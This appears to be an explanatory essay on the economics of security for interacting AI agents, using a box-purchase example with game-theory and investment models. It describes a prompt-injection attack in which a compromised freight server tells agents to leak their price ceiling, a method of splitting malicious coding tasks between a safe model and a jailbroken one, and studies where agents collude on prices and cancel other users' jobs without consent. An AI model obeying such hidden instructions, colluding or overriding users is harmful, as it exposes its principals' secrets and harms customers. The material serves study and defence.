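# The political economy of multi-agent AI security and who gains from investment in it

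## AI agents, their security and the parties with a stake in it

Multi-agent security is the protection of AI agents, and of the people and firms around them, from threats that arise or grow when agents interact. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software. Firms already use agents to write code, answer customers and bargain with suppliers, and as more firms do so, their agents will interact more often. The safety of these interactions depends partly on engineering, but also on who has a reason to pay for it. That second question belongs to political economy, the study of how money, interests and power determine what gets made, who pays for it and who gains.

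### A purchase that involves three firms

Suppose a grocery chain asks an AI agent to buy 40,000 cardboard boxes and gives it a confidential limit of 60 cents a box. A box-maker has its own agent to answer enquiries and negotiate prices. Both agents look up freight rates on a third firm's tool server, a computer that offers functions to any agent that connects to it. The agents use shared technical formats, MCP to connect to tools and A2A to connect to other agents.

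*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, distinguishes an agent from a single prompt to a language model by the loop in which the agent runs. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, the result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats. The chain's agent and the box-maker's agent form a multi-agent system because each can affect what the other does or knows. A message between them or a file that both can edit is enough.

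The chain is its agent's principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. Economists have long studied what goes wrong between human principals and the people they hire, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) extends the comparison to AI. A contract cannot cover every case, and neither can the goals a designer sets for an AI system, so nobody can be certain what the agent is pursuing. A human buyer who leaks the ceiling may lose the job, but dismissal and liability do not deter an AI agent, as Reid and colleagues point out. Any deterrent therefore has to work on the firms behind the agent.

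The example is slightly ahead of current practice. Pactum's agents already negotiate with suppliers on Walmart's behalf, but in August 2026 Reid and colleagues reported that the suppliers' side was still human. The companies they consulted, including marketplaces and insurers, mostly kept their agents for internal work or limited customer-facing agents to a narrow script. That caution protects them less than it might seem to, because some customers may send their own agents to a service agent built for humans. The firm would then be part of a multi-agent system without having decided to join one.

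The best-known threat to agents in this position is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. The attack works because a language model receives its principal's instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which instructions have its principal's authority.

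Suppose an attacker gets into the freight server, perhaps by contributing a routine-looking update. The server still returns correct freight rates, so nobody notices. But each reply also contains a line instructing any agent to include its price ceiling in its next query. If the chain's agent complies, the attacker learns the ceiling and can sell it to the box-maker. A box-maker that would have settled for 50 cents now holds out for 60, and the chain pays $4,000 more for the order.

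Every agent that asks for a freight rate receives the same line, not just the grocery chain's. In a similar hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, agents also pass the instructions on in their summaries, and within hours the instructions are running at dozens of organisations that have no business relationship with one another. One server with poisoned tool definitions (the descriptions from which an agent learns what a tool does) exposes every agent that connects to it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) says that such a server compromises them all. That is probably too strong, because agents differ in whether they obey, and a firm can strip anything that looks like an instruction out of a tool's output, or first pass the output through a model that has no permission to act. Outside the laboratory, Riegler and Gautam (cited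 by Reid and colleagues) documented 506 attempted injections in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, though some of the agents that read those posts will have ignored them.

### Three meanings of "AI security"

Everyone with an interest in the freight server would say that they favour AI security, and they could easily be talking about different things.

For the grocery chain, the phrase most likely means protecting AI systems: stopping its agent from obeying strangers, its data from leaking and anyone from tampering with the underlying model. Deployers (organisations that use a model or agent in their own operations) and model providers (companies that develop models and sell access to them) tend to use it this way because the systems at risk are theirs. Much academic work has the same focus, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues complain that it studies only one model at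 a time.

Governments and defence researchers are more often concerned with protecting others from attacks that AI makes possible. In these attacks, the AI may work exactly as its user intends, and the victim is a third party, such as a hospital or a power company. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a research system called Autoattacker, in which one agent plans an intrusion and another generates the attack, and they expect multi-agent systems to make sophisticated attacks possible for smaller states and non-state groups. An essay by three researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a further danger that does not involve criminals. If two states set cyber agents against each other, the attacking and defending agents might each learn that aggression works best and draw their governments into escalating retaliation.

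Security vendors may well use the phrase differently, to mean defending software with AI. For example, Google DeepMind's CodeMender finds flaws in code and writes patches, and a separate agent checks each patch before a human reviews it. Model providers also have reason to like this meaning, since it lets them present their models as security products.

People use the phrase loosely, and a single company can use it in all three ways. The difference matters for budgets because a system that patches software does not stop the grocery chain's agent from obeying a hidden line of text, nor does a filter on that agent protect a hospital from somebody who attacks it with an agent of their own. An announcement of money for AI security is of little use until one knows which of these the money will buy, and for whom.

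### Multi-agent security as a field

The term "multi-agent security" first appeared at a 2023 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, then listed it among seven factors that can make interacting agents fail. They say the subject had been neglected because multi-agent systems were still rare and researchers had not yet solved the simpler problem of making one agent safe. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues set out to make the subject a discipline. Their definition covers threats that interaction creates or amplifies, defences against those threats, the losses in performance and coordination that the defences cause, and the places where agents interact with people and institutions.

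The definition is very broad. They say openly that they are looking ahead to threats that the structure of these systems permits but few people have yet observed, so much of their evidence comes from experiments and simulations. Defining the field broadly also gives it a claim on more budgets, because it covers more problems.

Under existing rules, certification applies to a model, liability falls on a deployer, and an audit follows a single chain of responsibility. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that this focus on one model or one firm is a poor fit for multi-agent systems because of two properties of those systems, compositionality and emergence.

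Compositionality concerns whether a system made of safe parts is itself safe. Suppose the chain's agent can read the price ceiling but cannot write to strangers, while a delivery firm's booking agent can email anyone but does not have the ceiling. Each agent would pass an inspection on its own, but once they start exchanging messages, the pair can leak the ceiling.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) turns this pattern into a theorem, and the proof needs only three capabilities. Call reading the ceiling *a*, writing to strangers *b*, and leaking the ceiling *c*, and suppose that *c* requires both of the others:

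*a* and *b* → *c*

An agent with only *a* cannot reach *c*, and neither can an agent with only *b*, but together they can, because *c* requires both capabilities. If a single capability were always enough to open up the next, one of the agents could reach alone anything the pair could reach together, and testing each agent separately would be sufficient. A map that records only links from one capability to another therefore misses the danger. This minimal counterexample rules out any general guarantee from checking components one by one, but it does not show how often real combinations go wrong.

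An experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024), cited by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, gives some idea of the size of the effect. They split the task of writing vulnerable code between Claude 3 Opus, which was capable but trained to refuse harmful requests, and a weaker Llama 2 model whose safeguards they had bypassed. Either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the two together succeeded 43% of the time. Both models are long out of date, but the method of sending the hard, innocent-looking steps to one model and the plainly malicious steps to the other does not depend on them. Whoever ends up running the code bears the security risk. Somebody would have to test agents from several companies together to catch such combinations in advance, and SIPRI's researchers found no framework that requires or even enables laboratories to do this.

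Emergence is the appearance in a group of behaviour that its members do not show alone. It can cause harm even when no single agent is at fault. For example, a dozen box-makers might each use an agent with orders to maximise profit. If each agent observes that rivals match every price cut and often follow a rise, prices could settle well above the competitive level without an attacker, a malfunction or any messages between the agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) obtained this kind of collusion in a simulated market, even though every agent had instructions meant to keep it safe. Something similar has happened in a real market with simpler software. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins in places with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms.

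Price-fixing is arguably a matter for competition authorities, and calling it a security problem may stretch the term. Neither property makes rules for single models useless, because many failures in groups of agents start with one agent's mistake. Reid and colleagues cite a test of a three-stage chain of agents in which a flawed plan at the first stage was the strongest predictor of failure at the end. Better individual agents would prevent some of the damage, but inspectors cannot establish that a market is safe by certifying each agent separately.

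### What the parties stand to gain

In the price-fixing case, the firms that run the agents profit at their customers' expense. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. The freight server's operator also creates one if it skips a code review. The operator saves a few days' wages, but the grocery chain loses $4,000, and any number of other customers may lose as much.

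The damage can spread to people who do not use agents. Hadfield and Koh observe that mistakes by shopping agents average out and leave market prices unchanged only if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent. If a server misleads hundreds of buyers in the same direction, their mistakes are no longer independent, and prices shift for everybody.

If the operator does carry out the review, every firm that connects is safer, including any that refused to contribute. A public good is something that benefits everyone in a group whether or not they paid for it, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues treat the security of the whole network of agents as one. Who ends up bearing the cost of the review is a separate question, which economists call incidence. A law might require the operator to pay, but the operator may then raise its fees and the grocery chain may raise its prices to match,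 so that shoppers who have never heard of the server end up paying for the review.

Money spent on security can bring a party four kinds of gain. Avoided loss is the cost of an incident that does not happen. Revenue comes from selling protection, or from selling other things to customers who now feel safe. Bargaining power is the ability to set terms because others depend on the party. Legitimacy is other people's acceptance that the party is fit to operate or to make the rules. The parties have very unequal access to these gains.

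| Party | Place in the box purchase | What it may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Supply the models inside both agents | Revenue from customers who trust the models; legitimacy with regulators; fewer costly incidents |
| Deployers | The grocery chain and the box-maker | Mainly avoided loss; some bargaining power if partners must meet their standards |
| Security vendors | Sell a filter for what agents read | Revenue |
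| Operators of identity, payment and tool services | Check who an agent is, move the money, run the server | Fees; bargaining power over everyone who needs the service |
| Insurers | Cover the chain's losses | Premiums; fewer claims; power to set conditions for cover |
| States | Make the rules and investigate crimes | Avoided loss to infrastructure; legitimacy as protectors; leverage over firms and other states |
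| Researchers | Look for flaws in the server and the agents | Grants and salaries; professional standing |
| Users | The chain's purchasing staff | Avoided loss, including blame for an agent's mistakes |
| Outsiders | Shoppers, and firms that never used the server | Avoided loss only |

These categories overlap in practice. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues thank OpenAI, a model provider, as one of their funders, and the group includes staff of the software company SAP, the chipmaker Qualcomm and the security vendor Zenity.

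A single measure can also benefit different parties in different ways. Suppose the freight server starts admitting only agents with an identity certificate from a central registry. The grocery chain avoids some losses. The registry collects a fee for each certificate and gains some control over who can trade, because it can turn agents away. A government that made the certificates compulsory could tell voters that it had acted. A shopper might save a fraction of a cent on the box if the chain passes on its savings.

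## Why each firm spends less on shared security than the group needs

In this section, security means protecting agents and tools from tampering, both for the firm that runs them and for everyone connected to them. The firm that runs them pays for this protection, and how much it is willing to spend depends on how much of the damage it would bear itself. The operator of the freight server, for example, decides how carefully to review its code, but the firms that connect to the server bear most of the damage from a careless decision.

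### One firm's budget

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model of a security budget in 2002. A firm has something to protect, such as a database or a tool server. If it spends nothing extra, attackers break in with probability *v*, and a break-in costs the firm *L*, so its expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* on security lowers the probability to *S*. One of the formulas that Gordon and Loeb use for *S* is

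*S = v / (αz + 1)^β*

where *α* and *β* describe how much protection the money buys. The first pounds buy the most, because a sensible firm starts with the cheap fixes that stop common attacks.

The firm wants the sum of its expected loss and its spending to be as small as possible:

*vL / (αz + 1)^β + z*

It should keep spending until the next pound saves exactly a pound. Differentiating the first term gives the saving from the next pound, *αβvL / (αz + 1)^(β+1)*. Setting this equal to 1 and solving for *z* gives

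*z = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α*

If *αβvL* is 1 or less, even the first pound saves no more than a pound, and the firm spends nothing.

Suppose a break-in at a tool server would do £1 million of damage, with *v* = 0.5, *α* = 0.00001 and *β* = 1. If the operator bears the whole loss, *αβvL* is 5, so the operator spends (√5 − 1)/0.00001, or about £124,000. That spending cuts the chance of a break-in from 50% to about 22%, and the expected loss from £500,000 to about £224,000.

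If the operator instead bears only £200,000 of the damage and the connected firms bear the other £800,000, *αβvL* is exactly 1. The operator then spends nothing, and the chance of a break-in stays at 50%. Spending £124,000 would have cut the combined expected loss by about £276,000, so the group is some £153,000 worse off than it could be, even though spending nothing minimises the operator's own expected costs.

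The operator spends nothing in this example because of the numbers chosen. An operator that bore half the loss would spend about £58,000. With £20 million at stake instead of £1 million, an operator that bore a fifth of the loss would spend about £347,000, still far short of the £900,000 that would be best for the group.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad classes of formula for *S*, a firm should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of its expected loss. This ceiling is the model's best-known result. For the formula above, the ceiling is *(β/(β+1))^(β+1)*, which is 25% when *β* is 1 and approaches 37% as *β* grows. The £124,000 is just under 25% of £500,000.

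The ceiling holds only if each extra pound buys less protection than the one before, no amount of spending removes the risk completely, and the firm considers only its average loss and gives no extra weight to a ruinous one. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to the model for managers, reports that mathematicians later extended the ceiling to many other formulas, but that Willemson and Hausken found some for which it fails. It can fail, for example, when a defence achieves little until it is nearly complete, because later pounds then buy more protection than early ones.

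For a shared network, the larger problem is that *L* counts only the firm's own loss. The operator that bears £200,000 has an expected loss of £100,000, so the 37% rule would limit its spending to £37,000, when the best amount for the group is £124,000. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues later extended the model by adding outsiders' losses to the firm's own. The extended model gives the best amount for the group, but a firm that bears only its own losses still has no reason to spend that much.

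The connected firms could offer to pay for the review, since they stand to lose £800,000, but they cannot easily see whether the operator did the work. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a model published by the Bank of Canada, this problem alone makes firms under-invest, even when the people at risk are their own paying clients. In the model, either a legal minimum for security spending or a law that moves the losses from the clients to the firm corrects the shortfall.

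The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson had made the argument more generally in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), writing that security tends to fail when the people who guard a system are not the people who suffer if it fails. He used cash machines as an example. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money unless it could show that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. By Anderson's account, banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered more fraud, although American banks spent less on security. A comparison of four countries cannot rule out other explanations, but it suggests that bearing the loss affects how well a firm spends on security as well as how much. The argument has since become fairly widely accepted. In *The Cost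 of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the White House Council of Economic Advisers accepted that externalities may lead private firms to under-invest rationally.

### When better agents make a firm more cautious

Gordon and Loeb treat the system at risk as fixed, but a firm that uses AI agents can also limit its losses by using them less. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses both how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it. The key assumption is that to profit from a more capable agent, the firm must give it wider access to data and systems, which lets the agent do more damage if it is hijacked. Choi cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave their agents more privileges than necessary.

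Let *θ* be the agent's capability, *λ* the severity of the loss after a break-in, and *μ* the firm's readiness to make use of AI. Once defence is worth paying for, which happens when *λθ* exceeds 1, the most profitable level of deployment is

*θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)*

Greater capability (*θ*) raises both the first term, the productivity gain, and the last term, the cost of defence and of the break-ins that still happen. The last term grows faster as long as *θ* is below *λ*. A better agent therefore leads the firm to deploy less if *λ* is above 1 and *θ* is still below *λ*. If *λ* is 1 or lower, better agents never reduce deployment.

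In Choi's illustration for healthcare, with *λ* and *μ* both at 2, deployment falls from 1.5 to 1.0 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then recovers to about 1.7 at a capability of 5. In retail, where *λ* is 0.71, deployment rises throughout. These are index values, and Choi set *λ* by scaling IBM's figures for the average cost of a data breach in each industry. They show the shape of the relationship between capability and deployment, and are not estimates of what hospitals or shops will do.

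A firm that cuts back for this reason can still deploy more than is good for everyone else. If every pound the firm loses comes with *e* pounds of loss to outsiders, someone who counted both losses would replace *λ* with *(1 + e)λ*. In the illustration for financial services, where Choi sets *e* at 1, the firm picks a deployment level of 1.84. A planner who controlled both deployment and defence would pick about 0.53. A regulator who could only limit deployment would limit it to 0.26, to make up for the defence spending it could not order.

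The model has only one firm, and Choi notes that rivals could push a firm into adopting an agent it would otherwise turn down. The effect disappears if a firm can upgrade its agent without widening the agent's access, which seems realistic for many jobs. The grocery chain's buying agent, for example, does not need to read more files just because it reasons better.

### Three ways in which efforts combine

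How far a group's security spending falls short of what it needs also depends on how its members' efforts combine. The economist Hal Varian distinguishes three cases in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, using a city's defences as an example. The city's safety may depend on the total work everybody puts into one wall, on the height of the wall at its lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one.

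A shared list of malicious tool servers would be a case of total effort, because every report improves it. Each firm wants to work on the list only until another hour would no longer be worth it to that firm. The firm with the highest ratio of benefit to cost wants the best list and ends up doing all the work, because that list already satisfies the others. It still does less than would be best for the group, since it counts only its own benefit. Another firm may also be able to do the same work at lower cost.

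In the best-shot case, only the largest effort matters. If one company finds a flaw in MCP and publishes a fix that everyone can install, a second fix adds nothing. Here too, one firm does the work and the others wait for its fix.

In weakest-link security, the group is only as safe as its least protected member. If five firms' agents know a confidential price, it stays confidential only if all five keep it secret. No firm gains by being more careful than the least careful one, so each matches the others. Any common level of effort is stable, from none up to a maximum set by the firm with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. Varian adds that if the firms are identical, the best of these stable levels is also the best for the group. Identical firms therefore need only a way to reach that level together, with no change to their incentives.

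As more firms with different costs join, a system that depends on total effort becomes more reliable because it is more likely to include a firm that finds security cheap. A weakest-link system becomes less reliable because it is also more likely to include a firm that finds security expensive. This is a bad sign for networks that any agent can join, though few of them are pure weakest-link systems, since a firm can still filter what its own agent reads.

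A public register of what each firm spends on security could help a network with weakest-link security but harm one where security depends on total effort. Suppose one firm must decide first and the other sees its choice before deciding. With weakest-link security, the first firm can safely invest up to the best stable level, knowing that the other will match it. With total effort, the first firm may invest nothing and leave the second to invest.

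### Two games with ten firms

Suppose ten firms run agents on the same network, and each can buy a security measure for £150. In a shared-savings game, each purchase saves the group £400, which the ten firms share equally, so each gains £40. In an all-or-nothing game, the group gains £4,000, also shared equally, but only if all ten firms buy. The table shows one firm's net gain.

| What the other nine do | Shared savings: buy | Shared savings: do not buy | All or nothing: buy | All or nothing: do not buy |
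|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine buy | £250 | £360 | £250 | £0 |
| Eight buy | £210 | £320 | −£150 | £0 |
| None buys | −£110 | £0 | −£150 | £0 |

In the shared-savings game, each of ten firms can spend £150 on security that saves the group £400, split equally. A firm that buys gets back only £40 of that saving, so it is £110 better off not buying, whatever the others do. Nobody buys, and the group forgoes a net gain of £2,500. Group size causes this. If there were only two firms, each would keep £200 of the £400 and both would buy. With three, each would keep only £133, which is less than the £150 price, so none would buy.

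A firm will buy only if something changes what it gains or loses itself. Telling it that the others are going to buy would not help, because it would still save money by not buying. A subsidy of slightly more than £110 per purchase would be enough, and so would liability. A firm that does not buy leaves the group £400 worse off, and £360 of that falls on the other nine. If it had to pay them the £360, not buying would cost it £400 and buying only £150. Varian likewise concludes that, when security depends on total effort, whoever can prevent a failure most cheaply should pay a fine equal to everybody else's losses. The fine works only if somebody can trace the loss back to the firm, which is hard when a hidden instruction has passed through a dozen companies' agents.

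The all-or-nothing game has two stable outcomes. Either every firm buys, because a firm that dropped out would lose £250, or no firm buys, because a firm that bought alone would waste £150. Buying makes sense for a firm if it thinks the chance that all nine others will buy is above 150/400, or 37.5%. If the others decide independently, each must be about 90% likely to buy for the combined chance to reach that level. In a network of 100 firms with the same cost and gain per firm, each would have to be about 99% likely to buy.

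In this game, an insurer or trade association could promise to refund the £150 to any buyer if the others fall short. If the firms believe the promise, they all buy, and the guarantor never has to pay. Subsidising every purchase would waste money, because the firms are willing to pay as long as they can count on each other. A minimum standard can also give each firm grounds to expect that the others will comply, and Varian describes a legal standard of care as a focal point of this kind. Weakest-link security depends on everybody taking care, so Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which only a firm that fell below the standard has to pay. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so victims know they will be compensated and have less reason to be careful themselves.

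The all-or-nothing game is easy to solve partly because the firms are identical. Suppose the measure costs one small firm £500. It gains at most £400, so it will not buy the measure even if it is certain that the others will. The other nine gain £250 each from its participation and could easily cover the £100 shortfall, provided they can agree on who pays. A standard without such a payment would force the small firm to either leave the network or pretend to comply. Weakest-link problems can therefore need subsidies too, but only for the firm that would not otherwise buy the measure.

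### Experiments with AI agents

A voluntary standard is a written rule without a penalty. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule on AI agents that could gain by breaking it. Two agents each ran a firm selling the same two products. In every round they chose how much of each to produce, and prices fell as output rose. The agents could not message each other, but they could still collude by dividing the products between them.

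The researchers used small 2025 models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, sometimes pairing a model with itself and sometimes with another. They ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes. Severe collusion appeared in 50% of runs with no rule and in 44.4% with a written ban in the agents' prompts. Under the third regime, a program monitored the public market figures and issued warnings, then fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, then suspensions. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. One model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more on average under the written ban than under no rule.

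The result fits the simple condition that a rule deters only if the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. A written ban alone carries no penalty, so it fails this condition. It is less clear whether the fines deterred the agents in advance, since 81 of the 90 runs under enforcement had at least one sanction, and the program issued 427 fines in all.

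The effect may also be smaller elsewhere. The researchers scored collusion by the same two measures the program used to detect it, market concentration and specialisation, so the agents may partly have learned to stay below the thresholds. Each agent also received a notice every round with its status and advice on how to recover, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of these notices from that of the fines. Security is also harder to police than output. Everyone in the simulated market could see what each firm produced, but a skipped code review leaves no trace until someone exploits the flaw. In the shared-savings game, if an inspector caught only one in twenty of the firms that did not buy, the fine would have to be £2,200 to cancel out the £110 gain from not buying.

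Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied coordination, which the all-or-nothing game requires. They gave groups of users something to share, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. Either one agent served every user, or each user had a separate agent, with or without a way to message the others. The study covered 77 scenarios and five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

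Separate agents generally did worse than a single agent. In the computing scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers had more jobs than their overnight budget could cover. A single Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, separate agents that could talk achieved 30%, and separate agents that could not talk achieved 7%. In the clinic, agents had to find urgent slots in a full calendar. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent succeeded for 93% of patients and separate agents for 57%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the single agent succeeded for 97% and separate agents for 93%, while GPT-5.6 Terra did about equally well as a single agent or as separate agents. When four users wanted their code merged before a deadline, Opus 5 reached 92% of the best possible value as a single agent and 81% as separate agents.

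As the computing teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. This resembles free riding, but the agents saved nothing by standing idle. Paliskara and colleagues think it more likely that no agent took responsibility for deciding whose jobs mattered most. The remedies that worked support this explanation. In the code-merging scenarios, giving every Opus 5 agent the same order of priority raised the team to roughly 97% of the best value, higher than the single agent's result. A shared plan was enough without a leader, much as a focal point is enough in the all-or-nothing game.

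Other failures had a more mundane cause. In the group orders, an agent often checked out before reading a message from another user's agent. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 attempts unchanged, 46% succeeded. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised that to 73%. The designers of an agent protocol such as A2A can easily prevent this problem, and neither a subsidy nor a fine would have been the right remedy.

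The single agent is a useful comparison, but companies can seldom share one. The grocery chain would not reveal its price ceiling to an agent that also worked for the box-maker. Nobody attacked the agents in this study, so it measures how well they coordinate but not how well they would withstand an adversary.

Both experiments provide more evidence about agents than about the firms behind them. A fine in a simulated market is a number in a prompt. The agent does not lose a bonus, answer to shareholders, lobby to change the rule or face the consequences of a shortcut three years later. Behaviour also depends heavily on the model. In the computing scenarios, Opus 5 never cancelled or cut back another user's job without consent, while the GPT and Qwen agents did so about four to seven times per run. The results don't show how a company's board will treat its security budget, but they do apply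 to decisions that firms hand over to agents. If a buying agent ignores a written rule whenever breaking it is profitable, a firm that has signed a voluntary standard may violate it without any human deciding to.

### Firms large enough to pay for others

The ten firms in the games are the same size, but real networks of agents include firms of very different sizes. A common objection to the argument is that a large platform or model provider bears so much of the shared loss that it has good reason to invest for its own sake. Its servers go down, its customers leave, and the press names it even when another firm was at fault.

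A firm with a large enough stake will pay for much or all of the shared security itself. In the shared-savings game, any firm that receives more than 37.5% of the savings will buy without help. In the Gordon-Loeb example, an operator that bore 80% of the loss would spend £100,000, which is most of the £124,000 the group needs. In Varian's total-effort and best-shot cases, the party with the most at stake relative to its costs does the work.

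The group's gain depends largely on whether the platform can install the measure for the other firms. Suppose the platform receives 40% of the savings in the shared-savings game, or £160 per purchase. It will buy the measure for itself, but the other nine firms still will not, so the group's net gain is £250 out of a possible £2,500. If the platform can instead build the measure into software that all ten firms use, each installation costs it £150 and returns £160, so it pays for all ten. A model provider can do this by training a model to resist prompt injection, because every customer benefits. It cannot do this for measures that a customer controls, such as the grocery chain's choice of which files its buying agent may open.

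When a network is only as secure as its weakest member, a platform cannot make up for a careless member by being more careful itself. It can pay that member to improve or shut it out, and shutting firms out gives the platform a say over who may trade, which it may come to value for reasons other than security. Even a large platform does not bear the losses that fall on people outside its network. A provider may lose customers if its agents leak one customer's secrets to another, but a shopper who pays slightly more for cereal because a freight server leaked a price ceiling will probably never find out about the leak.

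## How model providers and their customers divide the cost

A model provider can make a model safer once for all its customers, so it is an obvious candidate to pay for safety. How much it spends depends on how much of the benefit it can charge for. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes this for one provider that sells a model to several competing firms. Safety here means fewer accidents at those firms, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency bears the cost of the accident, but both it and the provider can pay to prevent it. The analysis also applies to some protection against tampering, such as training an agent to resist prompt injection.

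### Four decisions in order

The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training. It then bargains with each customer over the fee for using the model. Each customer then decides how much of its own safety data to add, and finally the customers compete for buyers. Everyone considers the later stages when deciding.

The last stage is Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses its output, taking its rivals' output as given, and prices adjust until everything sells. The fees come from Nash bargaining, in which two sides use their relative bargaining power to split what they gain over having no deal. Each customer bargains separately and takes the other customers' fees as given.

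Safety affects a customer's cost of producing one unit, *c*:

*c = a + b / (effective data)^β*

*effective data = k + (n + 1)^ρ*

The cost with a perfectly trained model is *a*, which includes any accidents that training cannot prevent. Imperfect training adds a further cost, which *b* scales, and *β* sets how quickly more data reduces it. (Gordon and Loeb's formula for break-ins has the same shape.) The customer collects *k* data points and the provider collects *n*. The 1 stands for the model's safety before anyone collects extra data, and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's data transfers to the customer's task. The provider's points count for every customer, though each adds less than the one before, while a customer's own points count in full but only for that customer.

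Suppose *β* and *ρ* are both ½. If the provider collects 99 points and the customers none, every customer has effective data of √100, or 10. Raising the provider's data to 399 points doubles that to 20 and cuts the cost of imperfect training by about 29%. The customers could achieve the same by adding 10 points each. The provider needs 300 extra points however many customers there are, so with more than 30 customers, it takes less data in total for the provider to do the collecting.

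### What the provider can charge for

In Tsoy's model, each customer tops up its effective data to a target that does not depend on how much the provider supplies. If the provider supplies more, the customers add less, and final safety stays the same until the provider's data alone exceeds the target. Below that point, the provider's decision affects only who collects the data and the total cost.

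Suppose a provider has 40 customers with a target of 30, both sides have equal bargaining power, and every data point has the same price. Once the provider has 99 points, one more would save each customer about 0.05 of a point, or two points across all 40. The provider can charge for half of that saving, which just covers the cost of the extra point, so it stops at 99. The provider and its customers would together keep gaining up to 399 points, where one more saves the customers only one point in total, equal to its cost.

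Going from 99 to 399 would cost the provider 300 points and save the customers 400. Higher fees would pass 200 points of that saving to the provider, leaving it 100 short and the customers 200 better off. The customers could cover the shortfall and still gain, but each gains only 5 points, so none would cover it alone. By the time they negotiate fees, the provider has already paid for its data, so customers have no reason to reimburse it.

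These figures assume what Tsoy calls a subscription, in which the customer pays the running cost of its tokens (the units of text a model processes) plus a fixed sum. If the provider instead marks up each token to make its profit, this raises the customer's unit costs, so the customer sells less and loses business to rivals. With 40 customers selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), every £1 the provider earns this way costs the customer about £1.30 in profit. The provider can therefore recover less of the value of its data than it could under a subscription.

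| Arrangement | Provider's points | Points each customer adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token fees | 58 | 22.3 | 951 |
| Subscriptions | 99 | 20 | 899 |
| Cheapest way to reach the target | 399 | 10 | 799 |

All three arrangements give the customers the same effective data of 30.

Pricing has been moving towards charges based on use, the less efficient arrangement. The Information's *How Salesforce Is Overhauling the Way It Charges for AI* describes software firms switching to such charges from subscriptions, and an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects Anthropic's subscriptions to disappear. Charges based on use differ slightly from Tsoy's token fee, because a large customer may negotiate a minimum payment or a discount that works more like a fixed sum.

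Bargaining power matters for the same reason. In the example, a provider under subscriptions would collect all 399 points if it captured the whole gain, but about a quarter as many if it captured half. Anthropic's customers seem to be in a mixed bargaining position. According to the research firm Sacra, no customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although the five largest together accounted for about 25%. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the customers can leave at any time.

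In Tsoy's extensions, the customer's freedom to leave has a different effect from bargaining power. A rival provider or a free open-weight model lowers the fee by giving the customer a better alternative. That alternative does not change how much an extra data point adds to the value of the deal, so the provider invests the same amount as long as it stays in business. This result requires switching to be somewhat costly. Otherwise, providers would undercut each other until none could recover its spending on data.

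With the target held at 30, a provider that sells subscriptions would meet the whole target itself once it had 120 customers. Beyond that point, the provider's share of the gain does affect final safety. Halving the share lowers the provider's data by about 43% and every customer's effective data by about 24%. The largest providers may well have reached this point. Sacra counts more than 11,900 customers who each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over a year. But these customers work in many industries, and safety data that helps a travel agency may do little for a bank.

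### Why competing customers aim high

The customers' target is higher than the level that would maximise the combined profit of the provider and its customers. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take bookings from other agencies. The agency gains from those bookings, but the other agencies' losses offset most of that gain for the industry. In the example with 40 customers, a firm gains 14 times as much from a small cut in its own costs as the industry does.

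If the firms could agree to stop competing on safety, they would maximize their joint profit by having the provider contribute about 78 points and the customers none. Each customer would then have effective data of about 9 instead of 30. The provider's 99 points fall short of 399 only because the customers will aim for 30 anyway.

"Too much" safety here means more than is best for profits. Tsoy also calculates the level that maximises "market welfare", which adds buyers' gains from the product to profits but leaves out the harm buyers suffer in accidents. In the example, that level is about 26, still below the customers' target. Counting the harm to buyers raises the best level in most cases. It can lower the best level if training cannot prevent most of the harm, because safer models make production cheaper, and more production brings more of the accidents that training cannot prevent.

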